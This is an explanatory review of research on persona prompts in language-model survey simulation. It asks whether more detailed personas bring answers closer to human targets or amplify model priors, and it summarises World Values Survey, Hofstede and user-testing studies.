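# Do detailed persona instructions make language models copy the described values or amplify their own priors?

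## Persona instructions, target values and model priors

A persona instruction is text in a prompt that tells a language model to answer as a described person or as a member of a group. It can be a single line, such as "You are a farmer from Kenya", or many pages long. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026) note in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* that machine-learning researchers use "persona" for anything from one demographic attribute to the transcript of a two-hour interview.

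Survey simulation, also known as silicon sampling, is the most studied use of persona instructions. A researcher gives a model many descriptions of people, asks each simulated person the same questions, and treats the pooled answers as a substitute for a poll. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) list the usual purposes as estimating the distribution of opinion, probing the reactions of groups that are hard to recruit, and testing a questionnaire before giving it to real people. Others write persona text to tailor a model's replies to a particular user or to give a chatbot a character. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) also lists design work and the generation of training data. The supply of personas has grown along with these uses, from the small hand-written profiles of PersonaChat in 2018 to the large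 synthetic collections that *PersonaEval* (2026) describes.

Kutzner and colleagues call it an open question whether a fuller persona description brings a language model's answers closer to the described person's values. A human guesser does better the more he knows about someone, and people who write persona instructions often assume the same of models. Recent results conflict. Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, found no clear overall gain from listing several attributes, while Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, got closer to the human answers by stating values outright.

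### What "more detailed" can mean

Specificity is the amount of information in a persona instruction. For example, any of these four texts could describe Marta, an invented 58-year-old woman who cooks in a school in eastern Poland.

1. Group name: "You are a person from Poland."
2. Listed attributes: "You are a 58-year-old woman from Poland. You finished secondary school, live in a small town, are married with two adult children, and work as a school cook. You go to Mass every Sunday."
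3. Stated values, added to the attributes: "Keeping up the customs of your church and your family matters a great deal to you. You want a quiet, orderly life and have little interest in novelty."
4. Short biography: "You grew up on a farm near Lublin, the third of five children. You married at twenty-two and sing in the parish choir. When your sister left a husband who drank, you gave her your spare room for a year, and you still argue with your priest about it."

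As the texts get longer, the kind of information in them also changes. The group name contains nothing about any issue, so the model must rely entirely on what it has learned about Poland. The third text gives general values from which a reader can work out likely opinions. Some personas state the opinions directly. Those in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) describe a person's position issue by issue, for instance as noticeably more liberal on bank regulation than most people with the same general politics. The biography is the longest of Marta's four texts, but on divorce it offers only an anecdote that the model must interpret. Adding a childhood and adding values both add detail to a persona, but there is little reason to expect studies of the two to get the same result.

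How a persona is worded can affect the results, as well as how much detail it gives. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, sampled 47 papers and found three ways of assigning the role (direct address, third-person description and mock interview) and three ways of signalling the group, such as writing "Ms. Garcia" instead of "a Hispanic woman". In their tests on five open models, the interview format and the use of names led to less stereotyped self-descriptions and to survey answers closer to those of the real group. So if an experimenter lengthens a persona and also changes its format, the result can't be attributed to the added detail.

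### Target, default answer, group expectation and stated position

Suppose the question is whether divorce can be justified, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). The numbers that follow are invented.

The **target** is the set of measured human answers that the researcher wants the persona to reproduce. Here it might be 45, the average answer of real Polish women who share Marta's attributes and values. Targets get harder to measure as personas get more specific. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that finer categories leave fewer human respondents to compare with. Nobody in any survey matches Marta's biography. To get a target for a biography like hers, a researcher has to write the biography from a real respondent's file and compare the model's answers with that person's.

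The **default answer** is the model's answer to the same question without a persona instruction. It might be 75, for example. Kutzner and colleagues report that models without any information about a person lean towards the views of younger, better-educated and more liberal respondents. Researchers measure the default in different ways. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures it by asking the model the question without a persona, as many times as the survey had participants. Other researchers tell the model to answer as an average human being, which is already a minimal persona. Abels and colleagues measure both separately, using a "helpful assistant" prompt for the answer without a persona and a "typical human" prompt for the average person's answer.

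The **group expectation** is what the model has learned to expect of the named group, whether or not it is accurate. For churchgoing Polish women of Marta's age, it might be 25. One can probe it by asking the model how such people answer or by having it answer as one of them, and the two methods can give different answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that one model gave the same option in all 200 separate calls, although it correctly put the split at 70 to 30 when asked to describe the whole distribution at once.

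The **stated position** is the answer that the persona text implies when read literally. For a woman who cares a great deal about the customs of her church, the stated position on divorce is near 10. In this example, real women who fit this description average 45, because people's opinions on particular questions follow their professed values only loosely. The group name alone has no stated position on divorce.

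Writers on this subject often use "prior" to mean what the model brings to the prompt, which can be either the default answer or the group expectation. Marta's target is 45, the default answer is 75 and the group expectation is 25, so "the model fell back on its prior" could describe an answer that is far too permissive or one that is far too strict.

The two main rival accounts of what added detail does are amplification and copying. **Amplification** means that detail strengthens the model's prior, moving the answer further in the direction the prior already favored. **Copying** means that the answer follows the stated position, even where real people who fit the description would answer differently. In Marta's case, copying and amplification of the group expectation would both lower the answer, while amplification of the default answer would raise it.

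### The questionnaires

Most targets come from a handful of standard instruments, and some of the same instruments supply the persona text.

The World Values Survey is a long-running academic survey of beliefs in some 120 countries and territories. Its best-known product, the Inglehart–Welzel map, places each society on two dimensions. According to the survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the first (traditional versus secular-rational values) measures how large a role religious doctrine plays, and the second (survival versus self-expression values) measures how far people plan their lives free of obligations to kin. Answers to ten survey questions determine a country's position on the map.

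Shalom Schwartz's theory has ten basic values, among them tradition, security, achievement and self-direction, arranged in a circle with compatible values close together and conflicting ones far apart. The Portrait Values Questionnaire measures these values with short descriptions of people, such as "It is important to her never to annoy anyone", and respondents rate how much each person is like them. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) gives versions with 21, 40 and 57 items. These portraits can be used as persona text with almost no rewriting.

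Geert Hofstede's *The 6D model of national culture* scores countries from roughly 0 to 100 on individualism, power distance (how far the less powerful accept inequality), masculinity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. Hofstede warns that there is plenty of variation within each country, so its scores are a poor description of a single person.

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures how much people care about different moral concerns. The original has 30 items on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues used data from 25 populations to build a second version, which splits fairness into equality and proportionality.

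### Measuring how far off the answers are

Mean absolute error is the most common measure. For each question, take the model's average answer *m* and the human average *h*, ignore the sign of the difference, divide by the length of the scale, and average over the *n* questions:

MAE = (1/*n*) × Σ |*m* − *h*| / (scale maximum − scale minimum)

If the average answer is 52 and the target is 45 on the 0–100 scale, the error is 0.07, or 7 points. The measure doesn't show whether an answer is too high or too low, so a model that is 10 points too high on one question and 10 too low on the next has an error of 10 points.

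Another measure is correlation with individuals, which shows whether the simulated people who score high are the ones whose human counterparts score high. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 personas, each from one European Social Survey respondent's listed attributes and answers to the 21 Schwartz items. They then compared the answers of two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, with that person's own answers to 15 attitude questions. The correlations were 0.28 and 0.26. The best correlation anyone could achieve from the profile alone is about 0.44, because people with the same profile disagree with one another. This is how strongly the humans' own answers correlated with the estimated typical answer for their profile. The models correlated 0.59 and 0.55 with that typical answer, so they were more typical of the profile than the people who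 had it. Suchecki and Florès call this **over-determination**, meaning that the persona explains far more of the model's answers than of matching people's answers. In their data, it explains 2.4 to 3.2 times as much.

The spread of answers has to be measured separately from the average, because a model that answered 45 for every woman like Marta would have no error in its average but no spread. Abels and colleagues measure spread with normalised variance, which is the variance of the answers divided by the largest variance the scale allows. On a 0–100 scale that maximum is 2,500, which occurs when half the respondents answer 0 and half answer 100. Kutzner and colleagues think models fail most consistently on spread. Kumagae and Kaneko show that even the right average and spread on every question don't guarantee believable respondents, because the simulated people may combine their answers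 in ways that no human respondent does.

### Where the assumption came from

The idea that a description recovers a group's answers goes back to Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*. They worked with GPT-3, a model from 2020, so their figures are history by now, but their reasoning still underlies the field. A language model, they argued, holds many distributions of opinion and not one, and the right conditioning text selects the distribution that belongs to a given group. They named the degree to which this works "algorithmic fidelity". If *B* stands for a backstory and *V* for a vote, then

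P(*V*) = Σ P_model(*V* | *B*) × P_survey(*B*), summed over all backstories *B*

The method draws backstories from a representative survey, has the model answer for each, and adds up the results. The survey corrects for the unrepresentative mix of people who write on the internet, but the method doesn't correct errors in P_model(*V* | *B*), the model's answer given the backstory, which therefore has to be accurate.

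Argyle and colleagues wrote first-person backstories from the answers of participants in the American National Election Studies, covering race, gender, age, ideology, party, churchgoing and a few other traits. They then compared GPT-3's predicted presidential votes with the votes those participants reported. The tetrachoric correlations, which suit yes-or-no data, were 0.90 for 2012, 0.92 for 2016 and 0.94 for 2020. They were 0.99 or higher for strong partisans, but only 0.31, 0.41 and 0.02 for pure independents. Argyle and colleagues reasonably note that political scientists also find independents hard to predict. But the backstories included the person's party, which for a strong Republican nearly states the vote. Part of the overall agreement may therefore show that GPT-3 could infer a vote from a stated position, which is a smaller achievement than knowing how a group votes. Argyle and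 colleagues did not claim to simulate particular individuals.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to whole countries in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, calling it "cultural prompting". They put the ten map questions to five OpenAI models, the latest being GPT-4o from May 2024. The models were told to answer first as an average human being, then as one born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. For each country, the researchers measured the distance on the Inglehart–Welzel map between the model's position and the country's own. Naming the country cut GPT-4o's average distance from 2.42 to 1.57. With GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, it brought the answers closer to the country's position for 71 to 81% of countries.

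Naming the country cut the distance between GPT-4o's answers and Jordan's measured values from 4.10 to 0.36. Finland was among the exceptions, where the distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43. GPT-4o's default answers already nearly matched Finland's measured values, and the country name alone, with no other personal details, was enough to replace them with the model's much less accurate expectation of Finns. The results were similar for Luxembourg, Andorra and Switzerland.

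### One distance, several explanations

In the example of Marta and the divorce question, the target is 45 and the default answer is 75. A prompt with only the group name produces an answer of 52, which misses the target by 7 points. A longer prompt with attributes and stated values produces 20, which misses by 25.

The short prompt moved the model's answer 23 points from its default towards the target but didn't reach it, which is an **undershoot**. The detailed prompt moved the answer 55 points, 25 past the target, which is an **overshoot**. The error would also have been 25 points if the detailed prompt had produced 70, barely moving the model from its default, so the distance from the target alone doesn't show why the longer description did worse. The persona's effect was about 2.4 times as large with the detailed prompt (55 divided by 23), and this multiplier is called the **gain**.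 The model may have copied the text's devotion to church customs, amplified its own prior about Polish Catholics, or simply given answers nearer the ends of the scale because the prompt was long, regardless of content.

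## Studies in which more detail did not help or took answers further from the target

Only a few of the studies that report disappointing results from detailed personas compare a short description with a long one. The others compare no persona with either a group name or a list of attributes.

### Adding a country name

The smallest step in specificity is from no persona to a group name. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, tested this step on eight models with the 24 questions used to score Hofstede's six dimensions of national culture. The system prompt was "You are an average person answering a survey question", with or without the name of one of six countries: China, France, India, Iran, Japan or the United States. Each model answered every question 50 times under each prompt, with its randomness setting at the maximum. Luther and Brown converted the average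 answers into six dimension scores and added up the absolute differences between these and the country's measured scores.

Naming the country reduced the total distance across the six countries for seven of the eight models. The distance fell from 1,037 to 792 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 1,174 to 1,006 for GPT-5. For Llama 3.1, it rose by 37.6%, from 699 to 962. Luther and Brown report this rise as 27.33% because they divided by the larger figure. Llama's fit got worse for every country except the United States.

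The total distance across the eight models rose for two countries, from 1,310 to 1,489 for France and from 1,129 to 1,169 for Iran. Llama accounts for the whole increase for Iran, where the total for the other seven models fell slightly, from 1,061 to 1,032. For France, the total still rose by about 6% without Llama, and five of the eight models moved further from France when told to be French. Every model playing a French person landed closer to the American scores than to the French ones.

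Llama's large loss is partly due to its starting point. Its default answers had the smallest total distance of any model, with all six dimension scores between 33 and 67. Scores that close to the middle of the scale are seldom very far from any country's, so Llama's answers had much more room to move away from the targets than toward them.

The scoring is also coarse. Power distance, for example, is

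PDI = 35 × (*m*07 − *m*02) + 25 × (*m*20 − *m*23) + 16.6

where *m*07 is the average answer to question 7, on a scale from 1 to 5, and so on. If all 50 simulated respondents give the same answer to a question, its average is a whole number, and a change of one point on that question moves the dimension by 25 or 35 points. Llama's default score was 66.6, which is 16.6 plus 50, and its score as an American was 41.6, which is 16.6 plus 25. Most of its other scores fit the same pattern. So its 50 respondents were probably close to being one respondent, and a few changed answers could produce most of the loss.

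Even so, coarse scoring alone doesn't easily explain some of the shifts. Naming France raised Llama's indulgence score from 38 to 113, above the range of real countries. GPT-5 scored −4 on individualism when answering as a Japanese person. Luther and Brown think that GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, whose scores varied most between prompts, moved too far. Copying can't explain these scores, because a country name doesn't describe any views on leisure or family duty. The models must have drawn on what they expect of French and Japanese people.

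Naming a country in the persona also does little to bring more recent models' answers closer to those of people in that country. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models, in 13 combinations of language and country. They measured three distances on a scale from 0 to 1: between the model's default answer and the answers of people in the country, between the persona's answer and those people's answers, and between the default answer and the persona's answer.

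| Model | Default answer to target | Country persona to target | Default answer to persona's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.344 | 0.313 | 0.193 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.311 | 0.291 | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.368 | 0.309 | 0.216 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.317 | 0.297 | 0.216 |

The persona moved the answers by about 0.2 but brought them only 0.02 to 0.06 closer to the target, so much of the movement must have overshot the target, or gone towards it on some questions and away from it on others. Some of the remaining gap could never close, because Wedgwood and colleagues collected one answer per question under each condition and compared it with a whole country's distribution. If half a country answers yes and half no, any single answer is 0.5 away from that distribution.

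Wedgwood and colleagues got better results from the same information when they asked GPT-5.4 to predict how a person from the country would answer instead of answering as that person. The improvement rose from 0.031 to 0.073. Gemini and Qwen also did better with the prediction prompt, while Claude did equally well with both. A weak result from a persona prompt can therefore be due to the request to play a role as much as to the model's lack of knowledge about the country.

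### Adding a list of attributes

Taday Morocho and colleagues compared giving a model no persona with giving it a list of attributes. They described each American respondent in the latest World Values Survey by up to eight attributes: gender, age, education, employment status, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity. Two open-weight models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, then answered 31 of the survey's questions with and without the description. The researchers scored the models' answers against each respondent's own, across more than 70,000 pairs of a respondent and a question.

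They used two scores. The first is the share of exact matches. The second gives partial credit for near misses on ordered scales, such as "agree" when the respondent said "strongly agree".

| | Exact matches | With partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.273 | 0.537 |
| Llama-2-13B, no persona | 0.370 | 0.621 |
| Llama-2-13B, eight attributes | 0.366 | 0.612 |
| Qwen3-4B, no persona | 0.391 | 0.627 |
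| Qwen3-4B, eight attributes | 0.398 | 0.627 |

None of the differences between the persona and no-persona rows is statistically significant. Taday Morocho and colleagues write in the abstract that personas significantly degrade performance in many cases, which overstates these results. They also broke the scores down by 46 subgroups. Llama did significantly worse with personas in three of them: people who had never had a job, Jewish respondents, and professional and technical workers, the last only at a lenient 10% threshold. Qwen did significantly better in one, a group of four farm owners. With so many comparisons, chance alone would produce a few results like these.

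There were many small losses, though, and they seem to have come in groups that the default answers already suited, namely educated and better-off respondents. With personas, Llama's exact matches fell from 0.384 to 0.375 for the most educated respondents and from 0.379 to 0.367 for those on middle incomes. They rose from 0.329 to 0.362 for the least educated and from 0.347 to 0.366 for those on low incomes, whom the default answers suited less well. None of these four changes is significant by itself, but Taday Morocho and colleagues similarly conclude that personas can move errors from one group to another while the overall score stays the same.

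The test is a limited guide to detailed personas in general. Llama-2-13B dates from 2023, and Qwen3-4B is small. Demographic attributes are also weak predictors of an individual's answer to a particular question, and a model can do fairly well on exact matches by giving everyone the typical answer.

*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* reports the opposite result, partly using data from the same 2,596 Americans. The researchers added German respondents from the same survey, as well as the general social surveys of both countries, and tested six open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Prompts with a persona did better than prompts without one under every method they tried for choosing the attributes.

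Two differences in design probably explain most of the disagreement. The researchers gave each persona five attributes, chosen separately for each question from almost all the other answers in the survey. A persona for a question about abortion could therefore include the respondent's views on related moral questions, which are much more informative than occupation or income. The researchers also scored the pooled distribution of answers rather than the match with each individual. A model without a persona tends to repeat its default answer thousands of times, which matches a divided public poorly, so a persona can improve the score just by making the answers vary. The results fit this explanation, since the personas did better on contested questions than on questions where most people agree, while the default answers did the opposite.

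The same paper reviews earlier evidence that the relevance of persona details matters more than their number. Hwang and colleagues (2023) found that a respondent's three most relevant past opinions worked as well as a profile with demographics, ideology and sixteen randomly chosen opinions. Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025) found that irrelevant details such as names and favorite colors could lower performance by up to 30 percentage points, although their tasks had objectively correct answers and did not concern values.

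### Enriching a persona step by step

*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* presents the most direct challenge to the idea that more detailed personas are better. The researchers, most of them at Adobe, built personas at four levels of detail. The first had only age and gender, the second added education, the third a decision style such as "analytical" or "risk-seeking", and the fourth a background such as "urban professional". Each attribute came with a short paragraph about its supposed effects. The paragraph for a master's degree, for instance, describes the persona as valuing evidence and structured reasoning.

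The first experiment looked inside the models. Every persona answered 72 open questions about advertisements, websites and personal values. The researchers recorded the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that it computes internally as it produces text, and averaged them into one vector **v** per persona. They then took the mean distance between personas at each level:

*D* = average of ‖**v***ᵢ* − **v***ⱼ*‖ over all pairs of personas *i* and *j*

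*D* shrank by more than half in all three instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained to follow requests. It should have grown from level to level if added attributes made the personas more distinct.

| Attributes in the persona | Qwen3-8B | Qwen-72B | Llama-3.2-90B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 7.81 | 14.38 | 14.19 |
| + education | 4.40 | 7.55 | 7.89 |
| + decision style | 3.51 | 6.33 | 7.17 |
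| + background | 3.60 | 5.90 | 6.43 |

The researchers call this "persona manifold collapse". The exact values are uncertain, because a figure caption in the same paper lists Qwen-72B's distance as 9.79 at the fourth level and 5.41 at a fifth level that isn't in the table, but the direction is the same in the table and the caption. Most of the fall in the table comes from adding education, and much less comes from the two later attributes.

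Part of the shrinkage may come from the text itself, since personas whose descriptions have more and more in common might well produce more similar hidden states. Everyone with the same degree gets the same paragraph, and the bachelor's, master's and doctoral versions are similar, all praising analytical thinking. Format also affects the distance. When the researchers kept the attributes fixed and changed only the length and layout, the mean distance in Qwen-72B ranged from 9.94 for a 12-token table to 15.39 for a 2,050-token narrative (a token is a word or part of a word). That 5.5-point range is well over half the 8.5-point fall they attribute to added attributes.

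A more basic problem with treating distance between personas as quality is that there is no human target for how far apart two personas should be. A 30-year-old woman and a 50-year-old man with the same education may agree about most things, and a model given only their age and gender may exaggerate their differences. If these models show the over-determination that Suchecki and Florès found, somewhat smaller distances could make the personas more like real people.

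The second experiment did use human data. The researchers looked for pairs of demographic groups that disagree strongly about political questions, moral dilemmas or the appeal of websites, and tested whether the pairs that disagree most in the human data also disagree most in the models' answers. The correlations ran from −0.37 to 0.30, so the models reproduced the pattern of human disagreement poorly. But the researchers had selected pairs with large disagreements, so the size of the disagreements varied less and a correlation would be harder to detect. They also reported no comparison here between groups described by few and by many attributes, so the result is evidence against demographic personas in general and has little bearing on the effect of extra detail.

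### Simple personas and ideal customers

The same paper's best-known result comes from its third experiment, in which personas predicted whether brands' social media posts would attract high or low engagement. Across three industries (fashion, airlines and technology), personas with only an age and a gender were right 61.80% of the time. Customer profiles that GPT-5.2 wrote using web searches reached 52.66%, and expert-defined profiles 50.74%. Without a persona, the model averaged 49.88%. On a similar task with marketing emails, personas with only an age and a gender scored 70.00%, the automatically written profiles 58.57%, and the model without a persona 50.00%.

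This is weaker evidence against detail than it looks, because the rich and simple personas describe different people. A customer profile for ASUS, a computer maker, describes a semi-professional video game player in Helsinki who follows hardware benchmarks. One for Bulgari, a jeweler, describes a gallery owner in Seoul who collects jewelry as art. These are the customers a brand might hope for, and the people who react to its posts online may be quite different. A spread of ages and genders could be closer to the actual audience even if every customer profile were realistic, so the study can't separate the effect of adding detail from the effect of describing different people.

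Even detailed personas can fit a group poorly if they are based on the wrong people. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that personas fitted demographic groups better as they drew on answers to a larger number of earlier questions. However, errors in inferring people's demographics led to the wrong personas for some groups, which made the fit worse.

Two further tests in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* keep the attributes constant, and neither clearly shows that longer personas do worse. In one, the researchers expanded each of ten personas by about 1,200 to 1,500 tokens. Agreement with human moral judgments barely changed, falling from 0.82 to 0.78 for the best persona and rising from 0.46 to 0.50 for one of the worst. One would expect small losses at the top and small gains at the bottom if the original ranking were partly due to luck.

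In the other test, they wrote the same attributes at six lengths and measured accuracy on the engagement task. The personas of 15 and 1,570 tokens both scored 63.7%, while the one of 1,080 tokens scored 53.8%, the lowest of the six, and the one of 2,050 tokens scored 58.8%. Accuracy showed no trend with length, but the gap between best and worst was 9.9 points, about as large as the 9.1-point gap between the age-and-gender personas and the automatic customer profiles. Because rewording alone changed accuracy that much, it is hard to attribute the 9.1-point gap to the number of attributes.

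### Two null results with real users

Two studies of website and app design test detailed and generic personas against larger human samples. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *What Would GPT Click*, used twelve tests in which 3,431 people had clicked where they would go on a design to complete a task. For their main simulations, they gave GPT-4.1 a description of the whole sample, including its mix of ages, genders, education levels, personality traits and relevant experience, and asked how many people would click each part of the screen. The model's distribution of clicks differed significantly from the human one in 53% of tasks. Removing the description did not significantly change any measure of clicking.

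The detailed description also moved the variety of answers slightly further from the human level on the multiple-choice questions that followed the tasks. Kuric and colleagues measured this variety with normalized entropy, which is 0 when everyone picks the same option and 1 when people divide evenly among the options. Entropy was 0.72 for the human answers, 0.71 for the generic personas and 0.76 for the detailed ones.

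Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, compared GPT-4.1's choices between alternative designs with those of 2,073 people across 29 tests. The choices differed significantly in 44% of 78 tasks when the model used detailed personas and in 46% when it used generic ones.

These null results are useful because the designs came from real companies and the human answers from real users, but they are weaker as evidence about values. Where someone clicks depends mostly on the task and the layout, and if age and personality hardly affect it, even a perfect description of them couldn't improve the prediction. When a test had no data on its participants' education or personality, the researchers filled in figures for the general population, so some of the detail wasn't specific to the samples. They compared detailed with generic personas only on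 GPT-4.1, although they also tried detailed personas on the newer GPT-5.2 and found little improvement. All three researchers work for UXtweak, whose platform runs tests with real users, so they have a commercial interest in showing that simulated users are no substitute.

The largest effect in both studies came from simulating people one at a time. When GPT-4.1 received each participant's profile separately, nearly all the simulated participants clicked the same thing. They chose 1.16 different parts of the screen per task on average, compared with 9.00 for the real participants and 5.38 when the model simulated the whole group at once. The entropy of clicks fell to 0.02, against 0.61 for people, and the entropy of design preferences fell to 0.28, against 0.86. Individual profiles contain more specific information than a summary of the group, but asking for one answer at a time is also a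 different task from asking for a distribution. Kuric and colleagues did not run individual simulations without profiles, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed.

### Longer portraits of cities

*Can Cities Have Personalities?* (Khurshudov, 2026) tested a more recent model, GPT-6, by having it answer as Tokyo, New York and Paris, based on a written portrait of each city. The original portraits had 1,600 to 1,700 words, and the alternative ones had 4,100 to 5,600. The model rated 24 statements from −4 to +4, and the ratings gave four scores per city, such as how far the city favors formal order over spontaneity. Each score is half the difference between the average rating of three statements for one side and the average of three for the other.

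With the longer portraits, 11 of the 12 scores moved towards zero, and their average size fell from 1.40 to 0.74. New York's strong leaning towards spontaneity almost disappeared, going from −2.17 to −0.31. The longer portraits also used different sources, and Khurshudov wanted them to cover each city more evenly. A text that describes both planned and improvised city life gives the model reasons to agree with both sets of statements, which pulls the score towards the middle. The study has no human target, so it can't show whether the milder scores are more accurate, but it does show that a much longer description need not produce more extreme answers.

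### Further away, no closer, or narrower

These results are of three kinds, although people often cite them together as proof that detail backfires. With more detail, answers can move further from the target, stay about as far from it as before, or become more alike across personas.

| Kind of result | Where it appears | What changed in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Further from the target | Luther and Brown: France, and Llama 3.1 on five of six countries | Country name added |
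| No closer | Taday Morocho and colleagues: overall match with Americans | Up to eight attributes added |
| No closer | Kuric and colleagues: clicks | Description of the sample added |
| No closer | Kuric and colleagues: design preferences | Description of the sample added |
| No closer | *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*: moral judgments | Longer text, same attributes |
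| Narrower in spread | *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*: hidden states | Up to three attributes added |
| Narrower in spread | Kuric and colleagues: clicks | One person simulated at a time |

Only results of the first kind show the effect that copying and amplification are supposed to explain. A model would produce results of the second kind if it ignored the added text, or if it used the text well on some questions and badly on others. We can't infer anything about the average answer from results of the third kind.

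The customer profiles are hard to place in the table because they did worse than age and gender but slightly better than no persona, and they describe different people. Taday Morocho and colleagues also cite work by Li and colleagues in which simulated populations drifted further from real outcomes as a model generated more attributes for them, though in that case details the model invented may have skewed the descriptions.

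That leaves the Hofstede results as the clearest cases of a growing error, along with Tao and colleagues' earlier finding that naming Finland moved GPT-4o away from an almost perfect fit. In all of these cases, the only added detail was a country's name. None of the studies in the table compares a bare group name with explicitly stated values for the same people, so they can't show whether a description like Marta's, with her devotion to church and family, would increase or reduce the error.

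## Studies in which explicit values or richer profiles brought answers closer

Abels and colleagues compared personas that gave only a country name with personas that stated values explicitly, and the stated values led to clearly better answers. This is the strongest evidence that a more detailed persona can help, because the details came from real respondents and the personas were tested on questions that weren't used to write them.

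### Personas built from ten survey answers

Abels and colleagues built the personas from the ten World Values Survey questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, which cover topics such as the importance of God, trust in other people and whether abortion can be justified. They had a language model write one sentence beginning with "You" for every possible answer. Each respondent's persona consists of the ten sentences that match their answers. One of Marta's might be "You think abortion can never be justified."

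The model reads the persona and a new question, and the researchers record the probability it gives to each possible answer. To simulate a country, they draw *N* respondents from its survey sample, turn each into a persona *π*, and average:

P(answer *r*) = (1/*N*) × Σ P_model(*r* | question, *πₙ*)

The study tested twelve models from the Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Ministral 3, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 families on ten countries and territories. Nine lie on the outer edge of the map (Moldova, Taiwan, Japan, Iceland, Sweden, Puerto Rico, Colombia, Ghana and Jordan), and the tenth is the United Kingdom. The 35 test questions cover family, work, religion, health, trust in institutions, the economy, democracy and moral issues, including whether divorce can be justified.

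Value personas had a lower mean absolute error than the three alternatives (a typical human, a typical person from the country, and a list of demographic attributes) for most combinations of model and country. The alternatives did fairly well for the United Kingdom but much worse for countries that are scarce in the models' training data, such as Ghana, where the value personas helped most. When Gemma 4 had only a country's name, its answers moved towards the country's position on the map but consistently undershot it, whereas Luther and Brown suspected that GPT-5 overshot.

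The comparison with demographic personas is the most informative because both kinds of persona describe individuals and differ only in content. Adding the person's nationality helped demographic personas a lot but value personas only a little, so the ten sentences in a value persona seem to contain most of what the model would otherwise have to guess from the country's name. Most of the improvement appeared after a small number of personas had been sampled.

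Gains may be smaller elsewhere for two reasons. A default answer is likely to be furthest off for countries at the edge of the map, so they have the most room for improvement. Some test questions also closely resemble the ten used to build the personas. For example, someone who has said how important God is to them has nearly answered how important religion is. But value personas beat the country prompt on most of the 35 questions, many of which don't closely resemble any of the ten.

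### Keeping descriptions from implying too much

Abels and colleagues worried that a sentence about one opinion would lead the model to infer many others. It might portray someone who opposes homosexuality as conservative on everything, or someone who voted as keenly interested in politics, though real people are less consistent than that. So the researchers asked for sentences that would produce the right answer to the original question while discouraging these wider inferences. Marta's sentence might become "You think abortion can never be justified, but you make up your mind about other family matters case by case."

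When the model wrote the sentences without hedging, the resulting personas had a significantly higher error, even though they came from the same survey answers. Two wordings of the hedging instruction did equally well, and so did sentences written by GPT-5.4 and by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A true statement about a person can make the simulation worse if the model infers too much from it, and adding more text may fix this. The success of value personas therefore depends partly on careful wording.

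Abels and colleagues estimated how much each of the ten value items contributed to accuracy in each country. All ten helped on average, but the item on whether people put self-expression ahead of economic and physical security raised accuracy a lot for Japan and Sweden and lowered it for Colombia and Puerto Rico.

### Widening the spread without moving the average

Even with value personas, the models' answers varied much less than people's. The usual remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. A temperature *T* replaces the probability *pₖ* of each option *k* with a number proportional to *pₖ*^(1/*T*). Raising *T* flattens the distribution, but it also tends to move the average towards the middle of the scale, which can make an accurate prediction less accurate.

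Abels and colleagues correct for this with a second factor:

*qₖ* ∝ *pₖ*^(1/*T*) × exp(*β* *rₖ*), with *β* chosen so that Σ *rₖqₖ* = Σ *rₖpₖ*

Here *rₖ* is the numerical value of option *k*. A negative *β* shifts probability towards the low end of the scale, and a positive *β* shifts it towards the high end. A numerical search finds the *β* that restores the original average.

In this invented example with rounded figures, a divorce question has five options, from 0 (never justified) to 100 (always justified), and the model's answers for one persona cluster at 25. With *T* = 2, the first step takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1.

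| | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | Average | Normalised variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25% | 64% | 9% | 1% | 1% | 22 | 0.11 |
| *T* = 2 | 28% | 44% | 17% | 6% | 6% | 29 | 0.28 |
| *T* = 2, *β* = −0.011 | 37% | 45% | 13% | 3% | 2% | 22 | 0.21 |

Raising the temperature alone moves the average by 7 points. The correction brings the average back to 22 and keeps more than half of the added variance.

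The researchers chose the temperature for each question by fitting it to human answers on all the other questions, and the resulting spreads were much closer to the human ones. The method needs some survey data. It works on one persona at a time and preserves that persona's average, so it can't correct a wrong average or change the differences between simulated people. It adds variety only by making each simulated person less certain.

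### Real survey answers instead of demographics

Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) used much more detailed personas in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*. They gave Qwen3-14B about 175 of each person's own answers from the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe (SHARE), which interviews people aged 50 and over. The comparison personas described the same French, German and Spanish respondents by seven demographic attributes.

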